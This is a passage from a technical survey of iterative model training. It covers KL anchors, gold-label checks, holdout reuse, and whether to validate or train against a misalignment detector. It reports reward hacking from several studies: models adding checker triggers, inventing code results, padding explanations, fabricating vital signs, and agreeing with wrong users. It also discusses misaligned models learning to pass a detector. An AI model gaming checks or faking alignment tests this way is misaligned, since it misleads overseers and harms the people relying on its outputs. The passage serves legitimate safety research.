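Yang, Mei and colleagues proved that the loop always reaches a limit, and they describe this limit as the equilibrium of a game. Each player chooses a distribution over answers. A player's payoff is the average logarithm of the chance that its answer ties or beats the opponent's, minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. At equilibrium neither player can gain by changing, and each output has a probability proportional to

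base probability × F^(1/β),

where F is the share of the model's own outputs that it ties or beats. The blend with powers of 0.2 and 0.8 corresponds to β = 4/3. A limit need not lie near the base model, though. With continuous scores and a β of 1 or less, N grows forever and the loop ends at the top-ranked output.

WIND, a faster method, drops the logarithm and uses the win rate itself. At its equilibrium, each output's probability is proportional to base probability × e^(w/β), where w is the output's win rate against the model. Since w can't exceed 1, no output becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the base model. That cap is about 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

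WIND approaches its equilibrium at a *geometric rate*, which means that each update multiplies the remaining KL divergence by at most a fixed factor, 1/(1 + ηβ), where η is the step size and can be at most β. If η and β are both 1, each update at least halves the divergence. If both are 0.1, the guaranteed reduction is only about 1 percent per update, so halving the divergence could take about 70 updates. A weaker anchor (smaller β) lets the model end farther from its starting point but lowers the guaranteed rate of approach.

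This rate applies to WIND, not to repeated best-of-n. Yang, Mei and colleagues show that the two equilibria are nearly the same when β is small, and they confirmed this in a simulation with 100 possible answers. How small β must be depends on how common the top answers are in the base model. If a top answer has a base probability of one in a million, their bound becomes informative only when β is well below one in four million, which is so small that it barely holds the model near its starting point.

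### Averaging parameters

Developers can mix parameters as well as data. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) does this at three stages. During reinforcement learning, it penalizes KL divergence from a running average of the model's recent parameters. It then merges several models trained separately from the same start. Finally, it moves the merged model partway back towards its initial parameters, to recover knowledge that training had eroded. The result becomes the starting point for the next iteration. The usual KL penalty preserves knowledge but makes it harder to increase reward, so WARP is designed to obtain more reward for a given KL divergence.

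Two of the three stages pull the model back toward a running average or the starting point, but both move during training. The averaging therefore slows drift without limiting how far the model can eventually go. There is also no known counterpart to the 1 − 1/n threshold. Averaging two models' parameters equally doesn't produce an even mixture of their outputs, and it can make a rare answer more or less common than in either model.

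### Spending a limited distance well

When an anchor limits KL divergence, developers want as much improvement as possible within that limit. Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) tried to remove the part of the divergence that brings no benefit. In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, they first trained a "teacher" with little restraint on one fixed batch of answers to 1,000 mathematics problems. They then returned to the starting model and trained it to follow the teacher's changes token by token, limiting how far each token's probability could move.

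On three sets of competition problems, the starting model averaged 67.9 percent. The teacher averaged 73.8 percent and diverged from the base model by 0.041 nats per token. The student reached 71.1 percent at 0.010 nats, keeping just over half of the teacher's gain with about a quarter of the divergence. Tightening the KL limit on the teacher did not produce the same result, and it lowered the best score the teacher could reach.

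Staying closer to the base model helped in later rounds. After three batches, the student averaged 76.4 percent and was 0.037 nats per token from the base model. Without the second step, a second batch raised one model's score only from 73.8 to 74.0 percent and lowered another's from 70.6 to 68.4. But the limit applied to each batch separately, so it worked like a moving reference, and the total distance could keep growing. By the sixth batch, after the researchers had also changed how they built the training signal, the student averaged 80.6 percent and was 0.073 nats per token from the base model, or about 730 nats over a 10,000-token answer. The rewards came from known answers, so the experiment shows that much of the drift was unnecessary but doesn't test whether less drift protects against a flawed score.

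### Labelling what the anchored model could reach

A fixed anchor also makes the end point predictable. Developers who know the base model, the score and the penalty know roughly which outputs training will favour, and can check them before training starts. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. They assume that the true reward differs from the judge's score by a limited amount. For every output, they calculate the highest probability that an anchored model could give it under any reward within that limit. Outputs for which this probability is high are worth checking, so *envelope sampling* draws outputs for labelling in proportion to it. In practice, they optimize a model against the unrepaired judge, sample from it, and give extra weight to the outputs it still rarely produces.

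Envelope sampling has the largest advantage when mistakes are rare. If K bad outputs share a total probability of ε under the base model, finding them all takes on the order of K ln K labels with envelope sampling, but 1/ε times as many with samples from the base model.

In one experiment, a Qwen model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. A judge rewarded completeness, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. The researchers had a stronger model rewrite the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, then trained against the repaired judge. When the eight notes came from the base model, 19.8 percent of the final notes contained at least three invented vital signs. When they came from envelope sampling, the figure was 1.0 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for the base model before training. In both cases, training made the notes more complete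 by the original judge's standard. A language model stood in for the physicians who would review such notes, so the quality ratings are a proxy for physicians' judgments.

In a second experiment, a judge rewarded agreement with a user who believed a wrong answer. Optimizing against this judge raised the error rate from 3.1 to 37.7 percent. The rate was still above 33 percent after 256 labels on the base model's answers, compared with 2.1 percent after 256 envelope labels.

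Much of the benefit comes from labelling the kinds of outputs that optimization leads to, rather than from the exact weights. In the clinical task, labelling plain samples from the judge-optimized model worked at least as well as using the envelope, with one severely fabricated note in 192, against four for the envelope and 29 for the base model's samples. The weights mattered in a simulation where the judge overrated several bad outputs by different amounts. The judge-optimized model mostly produced the output the judge overrated most, so its samples revealed little about the others.

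### The price and the assumption

An anchor restrains good and bad outputs alike. If it keeps the probability of a harmful answer at four in a million, it does the same for a brilliant proof with the same rank and base probability. Developers who want to turn rare successes into normal behaviour therefore give up part of what the loop could achieve when they use an anchor. This loss is easiest to justify when the score is unreliable and hardest when an exact checker supplies the score.

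Like the quantilizer's cost bound, these limits are relative to the base model, so they help only if that model is acceptable. The anchor also pulls the model back towards faults that training could have removed. For example, the clinical model invented vital signs before any optimization, and keeping it close to its starting point would have preserved that fault.

The choice of anchor model can hide earlier selection. Developers usually anchor reinforcement learning to a model they have already fine-tuned, perhaps on the best outputs of a previous release. If each release is trained from the previous one and anchored to it, the anchor stays fixed during each training run but changes with each release. The distance from the original model can then grow without limit, even if every team reports that its model stayed close to its anchor.

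## Checking against trusted labels

A small distance from an anchor doesn't show that a model's answers are good. To find that out, developers need a *gold check*, in which people or an exact checker judge a sample of the current model's outputs. Gold labels can do three jobs in a training loop:

- As a *training signal*, they determine what the model or its reward model learns.
- As a *stopping rule*, they determine when training ends, or whether it goes back to an earlier version.
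- As a *measurement*, they go into a record, and training continues exactly as it would have without them.

Training on a label makes it less useful as a measurement. A model trained on the answers to 1,000 problems may do well on those problems without improving on others. Using the labels only to decide when to stop training optimizes against them much less, and using them only to measure the model doesn't optimize against them at all.

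### How many labels a comparison needs

Suppose judges compare answers from two models and prefer the better model's answer 55 percent of the time. Developers would need about 800 comparisons to distinguish this from an even split. With that many, they would detect the difference 80 percent of the time, and if the models were equal, they would wrongly report a difference 5 percent of the time. They would need about 200 comparisons for a 60 percent win rate and about 4,900 for a 52 percent win rate.

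The peak of the gold reward is therefore hard to locate. In the earlier best-of-four illustration, the gain fell by 0.09 between the fifth round and the eighth. If that is measured in standard deviations of quality, the fifth-round model wins about 52.5 percent of comparisons with the eighth-round model, and detecting that advantage takes about 3,000 comparisons.

### How long a clean check lasts

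If 1,000 sampled answers contain no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. A model with a higher rate would produce a sample with no failures less than 5 percent of the time.

One round of best-of-four can make an output at most four times as likely. The failure rate could therefore reach 1.2 percent after one more round, 4.8 percent after two and 19 percent after three. After five, the bound exceeds 100 percent and no longer limits the failure rate. These figures are inferred from the one-round bound, not taken from a published result, and they hold only if retraining is exact. They describe the worst case, in which the reward model ranks every failure above every acceptable answer.

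A developer who wants the rate to stay below 1 percent for k more rounds needs about 300 × 4^k clean samples. That is 1,200 for one round, 19,200 for three and about 315 million for ten. Checking again before every round takes far fewer samples. Ten rounds would need ten checks of about 2,100 clean samples each, even with a stricter confidence level per check to keep the total risk of a false assurance at 5 percent.

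The calculation also assumes that the check recognizes every failure. *calibrating alignment evals* notes that a 97 percent pass rate means something very different when the evaluation catches 60 percent of failures than when it catches 99 percent. If it catches 60 percent, finding no failures in 1,000 samples only puts an upper bound of about 0.5 percent on the true failure rate, and a rate of 0.5 percent could become 32 percent after three rounds.

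A checker's ability to reject wrong answers can fade as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a checker without reference answers rejected 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a stronger model's. A developer who measured the checker only at the start would later greatly overestimate the share of wrong answers it rejects.

### Mixing a true checker into training

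In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) also asked how often they need to use a true checker when training with their flawed arithmetic checkers. They trained two small models, alternating between a faulty checker and the true one.

Using the true checker once every ten steps was enough to prevent a plateau in cases where the faulty checker alone would have made accuracy level off. Accuracy rose more slowly than it did when all rewards were correct, but it mostly caught up. In cases where the faulty checker would have made accuracy collapse, occasional use of the true checker slowed the collapse only slightly, and preventing it required using the true checker every second step.

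The results differed because the models satisfied the faulty checkers in different ways. When the checker accepted "Certainly", the model put that word in front of mostly correct reasoning. The faulty checker then gave every answer the same reward, so the model learned almost nothing from its steps and could still learn from the true steps. When the checker accepted "python", the model wrote code and invented the result of running it. Rewarding this behavior directly undid the arithmetic that the model was learning from the true steps.

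Even when accuracy recovered, the model usually kept using the trigger. It had learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, so the faulty checker ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer. Checking only accuracy against gold labels would not have shown that the trigger remained.

The faulty checker's initial error rate also did not predict the outcome. One version accepted answers within a certain distance of the truth in either direction, and accuracy levelled off. A version that accepted errors in only one direction made fewer mistakes at first but did more harm, especially to one of the models. Another version rejected every correct answer written in English. Nearly all correct answers were in English at first, but this only delayed learning, because the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese.

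### An exact score beside the training score

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used the exact score only for measurement. The task was to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved, giving 124,416 possible combinations. A program could evaluate them all and work out exactly which features determined a decision. On the exact score, explanations earned up to 1 point for naming those features and no others.

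The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against one flawed checker at a time, while the exact checker scored every output. The model's exact score was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

| What the training checker did | Exact score after training | Checker's score minus exact score, during training |
|---|---|---|
| Scored explanations exactly | 0.838, 0.905 | 0, 0 |
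| Rewarded any set of features sufficient to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | +0.46, +0.56 |
| Rewarded relevant features without penalizing extra ones | 0.692 | +0.47 |
| Checked only the decision, ignoring the reasons | 0.714 | +0.23 |
| Misread each feature 15 percent of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | −0.15, −0.16 |
| Used access rules with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | −0.31, −0.38 |
| Had a language model identify the cited features | 0.865 | +0.04 |

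The sufficiency checker in the second row rewarded padding, because naming almost every feature is always sufficient. The model learned to cite eight features where three mattered. In the first run's final test on 96 new cases, this checker gave the explanations 0.940, while the exact score was 0.667. The checker that looked only at the decision gave nearly every output full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

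A large gap between a checker's scores and the exact scores didn't always harm training. The checker with a missing rule underrated the explanations by more than 0.3, yet training against it worked about as well as training on the exact score, because it still ranked most explanations correctly. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues could measure how well a checker ranked explanations by testing how often it preferred the worse of two. The sufficiency checker did so 21 percent of the time and the decision-only checker 50 percent, which is chance level. Three measurements together predicted how training would go wrong: this error rate, whether the checker tended to overrate or underrate explanations, and how often its scores were all the same.

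When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and models, the same kinds of failure recurred, but the size of the damage changed. The sufficiency checker lowered the exact score by about 0.22 in the original runs and by between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten later ones. The researchers tested several possible explanations, including numerical precision and the size of the trainable addition to the model, but these did not account for the difference.

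Even an exact score can hide a problem when it combines several qualities. On real access policies that the models had not seen, the padding model had the highest overall score of any version tested, 0.779. It named nearly every relevant feature, which raised its score more than the irrelevant features lowered it. The padding was visible only in the separate figure for how many of the named features were relevant.

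A stopping rule based on the exact score could have kept the sufficiency runs from ending below their starting point. It would not by itself have matched the gains of the models trained on the exact score, because stopping a run gives the model no new information about what a good explanation contains.

### Putting labels where they change the most

When gold labels are too expensive to collect for every problem, developers have to decide which problems to label. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen models on mathematics problems, using true answers for 20 percent of them and the model's own majority vote for the rest. Training still collapsed when the labelled problems were chosen at random, and also when they were the ones on which the model seemed least certain.

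The researchers then chose which problems to label by how much the true answer would change the update. Suppose a model gives eight answers to a problem, and five agree on a wrong one. If the other three are correct, the true label reverses every reward, which is the largest possible change. If the other three are also wrong, the true label gives all eight answers the same reward, which only cancels the misleading update. Using the labels on the problems with the largest changes mostly prevented collapse.

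That selection rule requires knowing the true answers in advance, so it can't reduce labelling costs. Wang and colleagues therefore trained small classifiers to predict which votes were reliable and which labels would change the most. They trained on the most reliable votes, bought labels for the most valuable doubtful problems and discarded the rest. This method, CARE, kept training stable. The table gives the average score across six mathematics benchmarks.

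| Labels used in training | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes only | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% true labels, chosen at random | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% true labels, chosen using the true answers | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20% true labels, chosen by CARE | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All true labels | 41.1% | 44.6% |

The stated goal was to find the best checkpoint in each run, which probably explains why methods that collapsed still have respectable scores. Better targeting explains only part of CARE's advantage. Training on just the randomly chosen, labelled fifth worked better than adding the majority votes, so much of the benefit came from discarding bad votes.

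In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), randomly reversing up to 30 percent of the true labels left the direction of the update intact, because unrelated errors on different prompts tended to cancel. Reversing the same share according to a single rule destroyed that direction. Majority-vote errors behaved like unrelated errors at every checkpoint tested, although training on true labels still gave better final results. A few gold labels may therefore be most useful for finding errors that many prompts share.

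### Choosing a model by its gold check

When developers use a gold check to choose a model, they also select for errors in the check. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and each wins about half of 800 comparisons against the same rival. Each measured win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so developers will overestimate the checkpoint with the highest measured rate by 2.7 points on average. Choosing it does no harm in this case, because all ten are equally good. A fresh set of comparisons for the chosen checkpoint corrects this overestimate, but it doesn't correct any bias that the judges share.

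Such choices can also build up over rounds. If developers train four candidate models in every round, continue from the one with the best gold check and repeat this ten times, they are using the check as the score in a best-of-four loop. By the same arithmetic as before, a particular sequence of models can become up to 4^10 times as likely. Selection is much weaker if they use the check only to decide when to stop a single run.

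Developers can avoid choosing results by their scores on the check if they decide in advance when to measure. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, fixed their main comparisons before training and used the first evaluation after a set computing budget, whatever the result. They had reused the same 200 test problems throughout, so they tested their main result again on 1,543 problems that no earlier evaluation had used. Training on problems of medium difficulty still raised accuracy on these new problems, by 0.8 points for one model and 1.1 for another.

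### Reusing the same test questions

The danger grows when earlier results influence what developers try next. If 100 sets of random guesses are scored on a test with 800 yes-or-no questions, the best set will score about 54 percent. But someone who learns all 100 scores can flip the answers in every set that scored below half, then take a majority vote on each question. The combined answers will score about 61 percent on the test, though they would score 50 percent on new questions. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) gives the general rule for this kind of attack, in which the false gain grows with the square root of the ratio of scores to questions.

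*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents ways to limit this problem for a *holdout*, a test set that developers keep out of training. It lists checking a stopping condition as one of the uses that can compromise a holdout. The paper's Thresholdout method compares a model's average result on the training data with its result on the holdout. If the two are close, the method returns only the training result. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and uses up part of a fixed budget. The number of checks developers can make this way grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the training data are misleading only a limited number of times.

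A second method, SparseValidate, gives only yes-or-no answers and limits the number of alarms. If there are only K possible sequences of earlier answers, the chance of a misleading result is at most K times what it would be with a fresh test set. In a run with at most two alarms, the nine answers before the tenth check have 46 possible sequences. To keep the error within five points with 95 percent confidence, a standard bound requires about 740 fresh test cases, or about 1,500 if all ten checks reuse the same ones.

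Ending training at the first alarm reveals even less about the test set. Training continues only if every check has passed, so the later models are the same ones the developers would have trained without checks. Reusing the test set for ten such checks therefore raises the total risk of a misleading result at most tenfold.

These methods matter most for fixed questions with an answer key. When people judge the outputs, every check needs new labels anyway because the model's answers have changed, so using new prompts adds little work.

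In practice, reusing the same trusted labels has done less damage than the theory allows. A later study of more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, described in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), found little overfitting to test data, although *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) had cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence of it. When researchers built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percent on one and 11 to 14 percent on the other. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of this drop to differences between the old and new images. In automated searches for good training settings, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no such overfitting in about 60 percent of runs.

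This evidence is reassuring about chance errors in a finite test set, but not about shared biases among judges.

### Validating against a detector or training against it

*validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that developers with a reliable test for bad behaviour should save it for the end instead of training against it. The post imagines a list of training methods, only 10 percent of which produce an *aligned* model, one with the goals its developers intended. Aligned models pass the test 90 percent of the time and misaligned ones 10 percent of the time, but a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass.

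If developers penalize failing the test during training, misaligned models will probably learn to pass it, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10 percent. If they instead train normally, discard every model that fails and try another method at random, a model that passes is aligned with probability

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50 percent.

In this example 18 percent of models pass the test, so discarding the failures makes any particular model at most 1/0.18, or about 5.6, times as likely. Training against the test has no such density-ratio bound.

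The post acknowledges that validation can't make up for a weak test. If 1 percent of models are aligned and aligned models pass only twice as often as the others, a passing model has about a 2 percent chance of being aligned. In practice, developers also use earlier results to choose what to try next, which allows some overfitting.

*when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that holding the test back isn't always best. By Bayes' rule,

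odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models).

Training on the test usually weakens the second factor but may strengthen the first. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 percent but made the test useless, the share would still be higher than the 50 percent from validation. The post suggests that this is most plausible early in training, before a model can easily fake the desired behaviour. Developers who can't afford to discard expensive models also have less to gain from holding the test back. For developers with a good test and a budget for several attempts, the post recommends using the failures to learn which training methods to abandon.

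Both the reply and a reader of the original post object that the attempts are not independent. In an extreme case, there is a 10 percent chance that every method on the list works and a 90 percent chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt then has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. But if the first model fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out and the chance returns to 10 percent. Developers who keep trying until a model passes will eventually get one, but it will be aligned only 10 percent of the time.

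Rollbacks within a training loop are similar to this case, because each new attempt starts from nearly the same model and uses the same reward model. A team that fails a gold check, goes back a round and then passes should count the failure as evidence too. The pass is more convincing if the team changed whatever caused the failure, for example by correcting the reward model.
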